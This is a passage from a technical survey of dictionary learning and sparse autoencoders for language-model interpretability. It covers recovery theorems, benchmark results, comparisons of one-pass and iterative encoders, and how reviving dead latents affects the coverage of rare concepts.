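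Weaker results show only that the true dictionary is a local minimum of some objective. Agarwal and colleagues review several such results for the L1 objective. One covers overcomplete dictionaries with low coherence and up to about $\sqrt n$ active atoms, but it requires on the order of $m^5k/n^2$ signals. For 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions with $k=50$, that is more than $10^{18}$ signals.

In *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013), Schnass studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the K-SVD objective. The analysis assumes a tight frame, a dictionary whose atoms cover all directions evenly. An algorithm can settle at a local minimum, but such a result does not show how to get there or rule out other minima, such as the states with duplicate and merged atoms.

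In practice, alternating methods often succeed from random starting points. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) lists this success among the open questions, and notes that alternating minimisation appears to break down above about $\sqrt n$ active atoms.

### Learning more atoms than exist

The theorems so far give the algorithm the correct number of atoms. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, found that it can do better with too many. They built signals from 3 of 70 random atoms in 50 dimensions, then trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms on 300 signals. To compare dictionaries of different sizes, they averaged the squared distance from each true atom $\phi_i$ to its nearest learned atom:

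$$\frac1{70}\sum_{i=1}^{70}\min_{j}\ \min\big(\lVert \phi_i-d_j\rVert^2,\ \lVert \phi_i+d_j\rVert^2\big).$$

This measure does not penalize surplus atoms. Up to a certain size, larger dictionaries came closer to the true atoms and had lower error on new signals. Beyond that size, 300 signals were too few to train all the atoms, and the error on new signals rose.

Sulam and colleagues derive an upper bound on the distance that reflects this trade-off. One part is the training error when each signal may use only one atom, and extra atoms can reduce this error. Another part allows for overfitting and grows with dictionary size, roughly as $\sqrt{nm'\log N/N}$ for $m'$ learned atoms and $N$ signals.

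One likely reason for the improvement is that more random atoms at the start give each true atom a better chance of having one nearby. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the results got worse when the researchers retrained only the atoms that had ended up useful, from the same starting positions. The surplus atoms must also have helped during training, but it is unclear how.

In a run with 100 atoms and 500 signals, each learned atom either nearly coincided with a true atom or was far from all of them. The accurate atoms were also used much more often, so the researchers kept the 70 most used atoms and deleted the rest. Their choices mostly matched those of an oracle that knew the true dictionary, and the result was clearly better than training with 70 atoms from the start. K-SVD and L1 coding also benefited from this pruning, though less, and the advantage shrank gradually as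 noise increased.

They also prove that, under a coherence condition, the learned atom with the largest inner product with a signal is always close to some true atom. This helps explain why the accurate atoms get most of the use, but it does not ensure that each is used enough to survive the pruning. In this test, each true atom appeared in about 21 of the 500 signals. If one had appeared only once, a surplus atom could easily have replaced it, just as K-SVD's replacement rule can discard a correct but rare atom.

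An unused atom can therefore be left over from successful training, and some dead latents may be too. A latent might fire early, help other latents learn features, and then stop firing. But a latent that is dead before the first step and never recovers cannot have helped, because it never contributes to a reconstruction. In Simon and colleagues' worst layers, most latents were dead at the start. A record of when each latent last fired would show how many dead latents had ever fired during training.

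The comparison also assumes that atoms outnumber features. In language models, researchers generally expect that even a very large dictionary may have fewer latents than the model has features. If so, a latent that dies after helping other latents could still have been used to represent a missing feature.

### The assumptions and language-model activations

The theorems assume that atoms occur about equally often, but the latents in language-model dictionaries do not. If each of a million concepts occurs in one token in 10 million, seeing all of them at least once takes about 140 million tokens, and training runs often use billions. The main obstacle is that frequent features contribute much more to the loss, and the proofs do not show that a rare feature can be learned alongside them.

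Features in a hierarchy are not independent. Arora and colleagues allow two atoms to appear together more often than they would by chance, but only by a constant factor. If a specific feature occurs only alongside a general one that is active on 1 token in 10,000, the two appear together 10,000 times as often as they would if they were independent. Feature absorption occurs under this kind of dependence.

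Besides letting errors cancel, random signs make the weights, and therefore the signals, average zero. The theorems therefore do not cover the large activation means that leave many latents dead. Features in language models probably have mostly nonnegative weights, as ReLU and TopK autoencoders assume. A second theorem by Arora and colleagues does not require the weights to average zero and tolerates more co-occurrence, but it recovers the atoms only approximately. It also limits the number of active atoms to about $n^{1/4}$, which is 8 in 4,096 dimensions, ignoring other factors.

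The linear program for square dictionaries does not require $k$ as an input, but Agarwal and colleagues' procedure uses it to set the threshold for small weights. Nobody knows the true $k$ for a language model, and it presumably varies from token to token. A wrong value can make mixtures of features fit better than the features themselves.

There may also be no fixed, finite dictionary to recover. Larger autoencoders split broad concepts into narrower ones, and some features may form continuous families instead of separate directions. Even the assumption that activations are sums of directions needs support.

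Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a condition for linear recovery in classifiers. They assume that a linear map followed by a softmax turns hidden variables into label probabilities. If the network's representation has at least as many dimensions as the rank of that map, the part of the representation that affects the labels is linear in the hidden variables at the optimum. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

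In the linear case, hidden variables can still outnumber dimensions, as in superposition. If at most $k$ are active at once and the true map has a spark above $2k$, the representation determines their values uniquely. The theorem concerns a network that has reached the best possible loss, and there is no known list of a language model's hidden variables to check it against.

### A test with known features

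*SynthSAEBench* lets researchers test what happens when several of these assumptions fail but the true features are known. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. Feature frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve, and the rarest features fire in about 1 sample in 2,000. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a child feature can fire only if its parent does and only one child of each parent can fire at a time. Further correlations link features at random. Weights are nonnegative, and each feature is a fixed direction.

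The researchers trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They treated each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matched best. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with a mean F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with the true labels, averaged 0.974. The researchers tested the probes on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the two averages cover different features. Still, a linear classifier can read those frequent features from the data very accurately, so missing information does not explain the autoencoders' errors.

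With a quarter as many latents as features, at least 12,288 features have no latent of their own. The average F1 score leaves them out because it includes only features that are the best match for some latent. The researchers did not publish a list of missed features or a breakdown by frequency, though they describe very rare features as hard to learn. Allowing more active latents helped the dictionaries detect more true occurrences of features but also caused more false detections.

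Autoencoders that select atoms by matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. When the features were squeezed into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders reconstructed the data even better but matched the true features even less well. The autoencoders seem to have used the overlap between features to lower the error without learning the features themselves.

When only 15 latents could be active, dead latents became more common in Matryoshka autoencoders and, to a lesser extent, in BatchTopK ones, even though both used an auxiliary loss to revive them. This increase appears to explain why the Matryoshka autoencoders' scores dropped at that setting. Giving each nested group of latents its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. Matching pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents, and ReLU autoencoders had no trouble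 with them as long as the L1 penalty increased gradually.

Rare features or surplus latents are unlikely to explain these deaths. The researchers counted deaths over 1 million samples, in which even the rarest feature should appear about 500 times. There were also four features for every latent, so the dead latents had plenty left to represent. Training may instead have settled into poor local minima.

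### Provable recovery for sparse autoencoders

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) adapted recovery theory to autoencoders. Its model uses nonnegative weights and does not assume that the number of features is known. It also allows for feature splitting by counting a second dictionary as equivalent to the original if its atoms fall into groups that each combine into one original feature.

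Under this definition, the features are identifiable if four conditions hold. Each activation contains a small, bounded number of features, and each feature has a substantial average weight when it occurs. The directions are nearly orthogonal. Finally, no feature may often accompany another:

$$\max_{i\ne j}\ P(\text{feature } j \text{ active}\mid\text{feature } i\text{ active})\ \ll\ \frac1{\sqrt m},$$

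where $m$ is the number of features. With 256 features, the limit is 1/16, and in synthetic tests recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that value. With a million features it is 1/1,000. A single specific feature that always implies a general one violates the condition, because that probability is then 1.

Their training method, bias adaptation, gives each latent a target activation frequency and adjusts its offset to reach it, which also helps prevent dead latents. DeSieno's conscience rule did something similar for competitive learning, with one target for all units. The practical version of bias adaptation, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different targets. According to the theory, a feature that occurs with frequency $f$ is best learned by latents with a target between $f$ and roughly $\sqrt f$. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens,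 the target can be anywhere from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000.

The recovery theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm. It assumes random Gaussian feature directions, a smooth activation function, fixed offsets, and latent outputs too small to affect one another. If the features are similar enough in frequency and there are enough latents, at least one latent converges to each feature within a constant number of steps.

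The required width is roughly

$$M\ \ge\ m\left(\frac1p\right)^{1/h^2},$$

where $p$ is the target frequency and $h$ is the strength of the weakest feature in the activations that contain it. If three features always appear together with equal strength in activations of length one, then $h^2=1/3$. A target of 1% then requires a million latents for every feature. With 50 equally strong features, it would be $10^{100}$.

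Chen and colleagues needed at most about three latents per feature in their synthetic experiments, fewer than their proof requires. They attribute the difference to interaction between latents. When one latent learns a feature, that feature disappears from the residual, so other latents are less likely to learn it too. The proof does not account for this effect and instead requires enough random latents that one starts close to each feature. It guarantees nothing about the remaining latents, many of which could be duplicates or mixtures. As in the work of Sulam and colleagues, a dictionary much larger than the true one makes recovery easier.

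The requirement that features occur with similar frequency also matters in practice. In tests with common and rare features, bias adaptation with a single target recovered far fewer of the rare features when they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. The grouped version still recovered a substantial share of them when they were less than a tenth as frequent. Features in language models can differ in frequency by a factor of thousands or more.

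### Agreement without known features

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee near-identifiability, because for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs.

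They also prove that two runs will nearly agree if both reconstruct well and their codes meet three conditions. Restricted isometry must hold for the combined atoms of any two codes that occur in the data. The weights must vary enough within each set of active atoms. The sets must also vary enough that, for every atom, two codes can share only that atom.

The last condition fails when a specific latent fires only together with a general one, because any two codes that share the specific latent also share the general one. Absorption could remove this problem, since the general latent then does not fire when the specific one does. Two runs could therefore learn nearly the same atoms even if those atoms mix the two features, so similarity between runs would not show that either had found the true ones.

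Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to TopK, adding them one at a time. The first allows negative weights and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value. The second penalises overlap among atoms that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-pass encoder with a five-step one. The table reports the same two measures of agreement between seeds as their matching pursuit test, but the codes now come from the autoencoders' own encoders.

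| Autoencoder | Synthetic: atom similarity | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia-160M: atom similarity | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With all three changes, runs on the synthetic data agreed almost perfectly. But that test put ordinary TopK at a disadvantage because the true weights could be negative. TopK needs two opposite atoms to represent a feature whose weight can be positive or negative, and it had only as many latents as there were features.

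On Pythia, only the first change clearly helped. With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. The full set of changes gave the lowest reconstruction error but slightly less agreement between runs than plain TopK, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. On the image model DINOv2, however, the overlap penalty raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. All the autoencoders were trained with an auxiliary loss against dead latents, so this loss alone does not make separate runs agree.

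The choice of activation function and penalty also affects agreement between runs. Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 66,000 latents on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three seeds for each method, and counted the latents that had a close match in both other runs. TopK produced the fewest of these matched latents, and an L1 penalty produced more than Group Bias Adaptation in three of four comparisons.

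Those comparisons cover only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33), ranked by their strongest activation or by how far it stands out from their usual level. The researchers chose them to avoid the influence of latents that rarely fire, so the results provide little evidence about whether separate runs find the same rare features. In the dictionaries trained with Group Bias Adaptation, latents whose strongest activations stood out more also tended to have closer matches in the other runs.

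## One-pass encoders compared with solving for each code

The classical recovery guarantees assume an algorithm that solves for each code, such as basis pursuit or matching pursuit, so they don't cover the codes from a sparse autoencoder's one-pass encoder, even if the dictionary is perfect.

### One step of an iterative solver

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, is a standard solver for codes with an L1 penalty. For a fixed dictionary, it minimises $\tfrac12\lVert y-Dx\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$. Each iteration compares the current residual with every atom and adjusts the weights:

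$$x^{(t+1)}=S_{\alpha\lambda}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha D^{\top}\big(y-Dx^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S_{\alpha\lambda}$ moves every weight towards zero by $\alpha\lambda$, stopping at zero. If weights cannot be negative, this is a ReLU with a negative offset. Starting from a code of all zeros, the first iteration gives

$$x^{(1)}=\text{ReLU}\big(\alpha D^{\top}y-\alpha\lambda\big).$$

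The first iteration is a sparse autoencoder's encoder in which each row is a scaled copy of its atom and every offset equals $-\alpha\lambda$. Later iterations also subtract $\alpha D^{\top}Dx^{(t)}$, so each active atom lowers the scores of atoms similar to it. A one-pass encoder lacks this term. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the same structure from the conditions for an optimal code and finds that a plain encoder is enough when the atoms are orthogonal.

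Take $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$ from the earlier example, whose inner product is 0.8, and let the signal be $d_2$ itself. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, ISTA gives:

| Iteration | Weight of $d_2$ | Weight of $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0 |

The first pass makes both atoms active. Later iterations remove $d_3$ because $d_2$ gradually accounts for the whole signal. The final weight on $d_2$ is 0.9 instead of 1 because of the L1 penalty.

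A higher threshold would not fix the first pass. The signal $d_2$ has an inner product of 0.8 with $d_3$, while the signal $0.5\,d_3$ has an inner product of only 0.5 with it. Any threshold that keeps $d_3$ inactive on the first signal also keeps it inactive on the second, where it should be active.

A trained encoder's rows need not copy the atoms. The row $(1.67,\,0)$ gives exactly 0 on $d_2$ and 1 on $d_3$. But if the dictionary also contains $d_1=(1,0)$, the row for $d_3$ would have to be orthogonal to both $d_1$ and $d_2$, and only the zero vector is. In an overcomplete dictionary, an encoder row generally cannot be orthogonal to every atom except its own.

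In 2010, Gregor and LeCun proposed Learned ISTA (LISTA), which shortens the search for a code by turning a small, fixed number of ISTA iterations into the layers of a network. The matrices and thresholds are learned in training. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) notes that the training targets were codes from a conventional solver, since the true codes are unknown. A later variant, ALISTA, calculates the matrix directly and learns only a step size and a threshold for each layer. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses LISTA to explain sparse autoencoders, whose encoder has one layer. Unlike LISTA, an autoencoder has no target codes and learns only from its reconstructions.

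### The amortisation gap

An encoder amortises the work of solving for codes by learning a rule once and reusing it on all future inputs. The amortisation gap is the accuracy it loses compared with solving for each input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this gap cannot be zero for a one-layer encoder when atoms outnumber dimensions and signals can combine at least two atoms.

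In their proof, the pre-activation of latent $i$ must be 1 on the signal $d_i$ and also on $d_i+d_j$, so $d_j$ must contribute exactly 0. This holds for every pair, so the pre-activations for the $m$ atoms form an $m\times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But the pre-activations are linear functions of signals with only $n$ dimensions, so the matrix has rank at most $n$.

The theorem requires exact weights for every possible sparse code. It doesn't rule out an encoder that is nearly right on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier theorems prove this kind of success for random codes.

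*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for noisy signals whose weights are 0 or 1. If an atom overlaps with another, no function of a single weighted sum of the inputs gives the exact probability that the atom is present.

They illustrate this with wet grass, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof points to rain, which makes the sprinkler less likely. The roof matters much less if the grass is dry, so no fixed weight on the roof is right for both wet and dry grass. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK encoders, in which a latent's output depends on the other pre-activations.

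O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic 8-dimensional signals, each built from 3 of 16 atoms. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, iterative sparse coding matched the true codes more than 10% better than the autoencoder did, and its dictionary was about 10% better. Part of the difference may arise because the true codes could contain negative values, which a ReLU cannot output. The advantage shrank when some atoms were much more common than others, as in language models.

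### Encoder or dictionary?

An autoencoder may give wrong codes because its encoder is too simple or because it has learned the wrong atoms. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by testing new combinations of familiar concepts. In a simple version, training includes signals that combine concepts 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. A classifier trained to detect concept 1 may rely on concept 2, which always accompanies it in training, and then fail when concepts 1 and 3 appear together.

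The researchers used FISTA, a faster version of ISTA. With the true dictionary, a classifier trained on FISTA's codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the signals contained enough information. When they kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, recovery barely improved, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

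They conclude that dictionary learning is the main bottleneck. But swapping the encoder after training doesn't rule out the original encoder as a cause, because the dictionary was trained on the codes that encoder produced. If those codes assign part of a signal to the wrong atom, the update moves that atom in the wrong direction.

Solving for each code during training produced better dictionaries in small problems. With 100 concepts, 10 active at once, and 47 dimensions, the codes from dictionary learning with FISTA had an average correlation with the true codes of about 0.5 on the smallest training sets and 0.98 with 1,000 examples. More data did not help the autoencoders in the same way. But the classical method also failed on larger problems. With 5,000 concepts, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and its codes were no better than the autoencoders'.

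These tests are near the limit of what any method can recover. In the researchers' sweeps, recovery with $k$ of $m$ concepts active began to work at about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions, which is 46 for the 100-concept problem. In Choi and colleagues' earlier test, an ordinary ReLU autoencoder learned nearly correct atoms with 768 dimensions, where the formula gives about 470. A one-pass encoder can therefore learn a good dictionary when the problem has enough dimensions.

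The differences were small on language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and used the codes to classify text in eight data sets. Average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA, 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% with the raw activations. None of these data sets withholds combinations of concepts, so they do not test the failure seen on synthetic data.

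Vafaii and colleagues also worked with Gemma 2 2B, and their results suggest that iteration alone is not enough. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is active, and active latents suppress similar ones. It also changes the dictionary update so that rare features don't have to learn more slowly than common ones.

With 524,288 latents, the best single latent detected a concept with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka autoencoder. Another iterative method, which trained its dictionary with the usual Adam optimiser, reached 75.1%.

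### K-SVD on language-model activations

K-SVD solves for each code and updates its atoms one after another, which made it far too slow for language models. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up with three changes. Its matching pursuit step uses a stored table of the inner products between all atoms, so after each pick it can update the scores by looking up one column. Many processors update different atoms in parallel. Each iteration uses a new batch of 65,536 activations instead of the whole data set.

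Learning 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations of Gemma 2 2B took about 8 minutes on a 128-processor machine. The researchers estimate that a standard implementation would take more than 30 days.

They evaluated the dictionaries on six SAEBench metrics, which cover how well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions, how easily a language model can explain the latents, absorption, concept detection, the removal of spurious correlations, and the separation of related attributes. Except on ease of explanation, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU autoencoder on nearly every metric and was broadly competitive with newer autoencoders.

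Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may perform alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. The methods could also share a weakness that comes from assuming that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Alternatively, the metrics may miss real differences between them.

A test on the image model DINOv2 compared the dictionaries more directly by computing both sets of codes with matching pursuit. On the larger version of the model, with 32 active atoms, DB-KSVD's dictionary explained 81.7% of the variance, compared with 79.4% for the TopK autoencoder's. But the autoencoder's best single atom for detecting an image class was 93.2% accurate, compared with 89.3% for DB-KSVD's. This doesn't fit the idea that autoencoders generally learn worse atoms.

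### From unstable codes to dead latents

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that one-pass encoding also contributes to dead latents. For a fixed dictionary, each signal has an ideal code under the L1 objective, and the encoder has to learn the mapping from signals to these codes. If some atoms are very similar, a small change in the signal can require a large change in the code.

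For example, two atoms with an inner product of 0.99 are 0.14 apart. The code that uses only the first atom and the code that uses only the second are 1.41 apart, so the code changes ten times as much as the signal. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a shallow encoder cannot follow such a steep mapping, and that training leaves some latents with negative pre-activations, where they receive no gradient. Their theory supports the claim about steepness, but the evidence linking it to dead latents is experimental.

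Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, adds two terms to the usual squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i\,x_i+\lambda_2\lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

The last term makes the ideal code less sensitive by discouraging large weights that nearly cancel or that fall on only one of several similar atoms. The factors $w_i$ adjust the L1 penalty for each latent. Training keeps a running average of each latent's activation and compares it with the mean for the most active 5% of latents. A latent whose average equals that mean has $w_i=1$, and one at or below a hundredth of the mean has the maximum, $w_i=10$. All factors start at 1 and change only after a warm-up period, because otherwise latents that start slowly would die.

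The table compares this method with TopK. Neither used resampling or an auxiliary loss.

| Data and dictionary size | Active latents, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similar atoms, 1,024 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47% | 51% |
| Synthetic, similar atoms, 1,024 | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 55% | 67% |
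| Pythia 70M, 4,096 | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

The new method left fewer latents dead in every comparison except the sparsest one on Pythia. On Llama, with about 32 active latents, it had nearly four times as many alive latents as TopK but explained less than half as much variance. But its atoms were more distinct. The most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.59, while TopK learned at least one pair of near-duplicates. Most TopK autoencoders also train with an auxiliary loss, so the comparison probably exaggerates the practical benefit.

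It is also unclear why the method works. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents to heavier penalties on the most active ones, but their formula penalises those least. Neither new term can revive a dead latent, because both have zero gradient when the latent's output is zero. At the value used for Llama, $\lambda_2=10^{-4}$, the last term should matter only when active atoms are almost linearly dependent, but they report that training often collapsed without it.

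The synthetic test may not isolate similarity either. The researchers made the atoms similar by adding the same direction to all of them. If the true weights were positive, this gave every signal a large component along that direction, and experiments by Simon and colleagues show that a large shared mean can kill latents by itself. Their language-model dictionaries without dead latents also show that a shallow encoder does not always cause latents to die.

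### Unused atoms in iterative methods

If a method compares every atom with every signal, a faulty encoder row cannot cause an atom to go unused, but an atom may still go unused because other atoms are always selected instead. Valentin and colleagues do not report how many of DB-KSVD's atoms went unused, and their description of the algorithm includes no rule for replacing unused atoms. In a batch of 65,536 activations with $k=20$, each of 4,096 atoms is used 320 times on average, so a typical atom has plenty of data. An atom that went unused in a batch would stay unchanged until it was selected in a later one.

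With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD wasted some of them in a different way, by learning a noticeable number of almost identical pairs, especially at low $k$. Fitting the dictionary in nested groups, as Matryoshka autoencoders do, reduced the similarity. With 16,384 atoms, the atoms were fairly distinct even without this change.

Matching pursuit encoders had no dead latents on *SynthSAEBench*, probably because they subtract each chosen atom's contribution from the signal before choosing the next. If a few atoms match a strong component that all signals share, one of them can account for it, and the remaining picks go to atoms that match the rest of the signal. Ordinary TopK doesn't subtract between picks, so the same few atoms can take most of the k places. BeFOND, whose active latents suppress similar ones, also had no dead latents on the same benchmark when tested with 4,096 latents, even as feature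 overlap increased.

There is less evidence from real language models. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 small, replacing dead latents with random directions every 15,000 steps. At the end, 11% of atoms were dead with the usual encoder and 22% with a two-layer encoder. An iterative solver had none, but its weights were never exactly zero, so no atom could count as dead. Its average code had about 19 weights above 0.00001, and the researchers did not report how many atoms ever had a weight above that threshold.

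Besides matching the true features poorly on that benchmark, matching pursuit never revises its earlier selections. Costa and colleagues warn that it may work poorly on data whose concepts are entangled rather than hierarchical, and that strong noise could disrupt it.

### The case for a cheap encoder

With 16,384 latents and 2,304 dimensions, a one-pass encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per token. Each ISTA iteration needs at least as many, so the 100 iterations that O'Neill and colleagues used on GPT-2 need at least 100 times as many as one pass.

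Matching pursuit can take much less computation. With DB-KSVD's table of inner products, 20 picks add only about 2% to the arithmetic of the first pass, although they must be made one after another. The table's size grows with the square of the number of atoms, which is a problem for large dictionaries. It has about 268 million entries for 16,384 atoms and a trillion for 1 million atoms, which would take about 4 terabytes. Without the table, each pick takes about as much computation as a full encoder pass.

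Speed matters most when training needs a lot of text. At the rate of DB-KSVD's 8-minute run, which had only 4,096 atoms, processing the 8 billion tokens used for the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries would take about 17 days. DB-KSVD's error levelled off after about 1.3 million activations, but a sample that small would probably miss a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens.

A slower method can also make up for the extra time per token by needing fewer tokens. BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same size at detecting concepts with single latents after training on about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many as Gemma Scope used.

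The other reason Bricken and colleagues used a simple encoder was that they worried iterative methods might be "too strong", a phrase the Stanford AI Lab quotes in a post about DB-KSVD. A layer of the language model processes its input with a matrix product and a simple nonlinearity, much as a sparse autoencoder does, so it may be unable to use features that only a solver can find.

Ignoring constant factors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts and 100 active at once, an iterative solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A model with 4,096 dimensions could therefore contain combinations of concepts that a solver can identify but a single linear readout cannot.

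O'Neill and colleagues consider this worry too restrictive, because activations result from many layers of computation and later layers can process the same information several times. In their GPT-2 test, the two-layer encoder's latents were the easiest to explain, with a median F1 score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for both the usual encoder and the iterative solver. However, a latent can be easy to explain even if the model never uses it.

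Interventions provide more direct evidence. Vafaii and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity in the model's output without changing the others. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.80 for changing the intended attribute and 0.85 for preserving the others, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. At least some of the directions BeFOND learned therefore affect the model's output, although the benchmark covers only attributes its designers chose in advance.

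## What revival does to the coverage of rare and safety-relevant concepts

The rarer a concept is in text, the less likely a dictionary is to have a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues measured this on their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries with 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave the model a short prompt about each concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

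In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents out of 34 million, so the frequency for an even chance was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

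Facts that a model knows well can fall below the threshold. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

### The most that revival could add

If revived latents were as useful as the ones already alive, the thresholds would move as follows.

| Dictionary | Alive latents | Threshold, about | Threshold with every latent alive |
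|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 34 million |

Reviving every dead latent in the largest dictionary would let it cover concepts about 2.8 times rarer than it does now. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would still be about 30 times too rare. Templeton and colleagues estimate that such a concept needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

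An autoencoder would also need more training text to learn a concept so rare that it would appear only about eight times in the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used. Templeton and colleagues think the model they studied may have orders of magnitude more features than they found, and that finding all of them with current methods would take more computation than training the model.

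### Rare latents that look dead

Revival can also destroy latents that already represent something rare. If a latent fires on average once in $T$ tokens, and its firings are independent, the chance that it does not fire for $W$ tokens is $e^{-W/T}$. The table gives this chance for the windows that three revival methods use to identify dead latents.

| The latent fires once per | Ghost gradients, 2 million | AuxK, 10 million | Resampling, 102 million |
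|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 100 million tokens | 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 1 billion tokens | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose a latent correctly represents a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens. Resampling with a window of 10 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of overwriting it at each check. Anthropic's longer window lowers that chance to 36%, but its procedure ran four checks over separate stretches of training. A latent that was correct from the start would have about a 17% chance of surviving all four. AuxK and ghost gradients would change such a latent more gradually.

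In real text, a latent's firings cluster within documents, which makes long gaps between firings more likely. If a latent fires ten times in each document that mentions its concept and averages one firing per 100 million tokens, it has about a 99% chance of not firing in a given 10 million tokens. Shuffling activations from many documents before training reduces this effect.

The same error could in principle inflate the count of dead latents in a finished dictionary. Suppose an ideal dictionary's $n$th most common latent fires once in $n$ tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens would then make about 47% of the latents look dead in a dictionary of 34 million, but only 2% in a dictionary of 4 million.

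Templeton and colleagues reported that 35% of the latents in their 4-million-latent dictionary were dead, as were 65% in their largest, so rarity cannot explain most of the dead latents in the first and probably does not explain most of those in the second. Their prompts were about the concepts themselves, so a correct latent should have fired however rare its concept was in ordinary text. If the dead latents had represented rarer concepts, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent should have been well below one in 12 million, assuming the search included dead latents.

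### Where revived latents go

A revived latent can learn a rare concept only if the concept appears in the inputs used to revive it. Anthropic's resampling drew its replacements from about 3.3 million inputs in total. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens had about a 28% chance of appearing at least once in those inputs, and one that occurs once in a billion had about a 0.3% chance. Most resampled latents must therefore have started from more common concepts.

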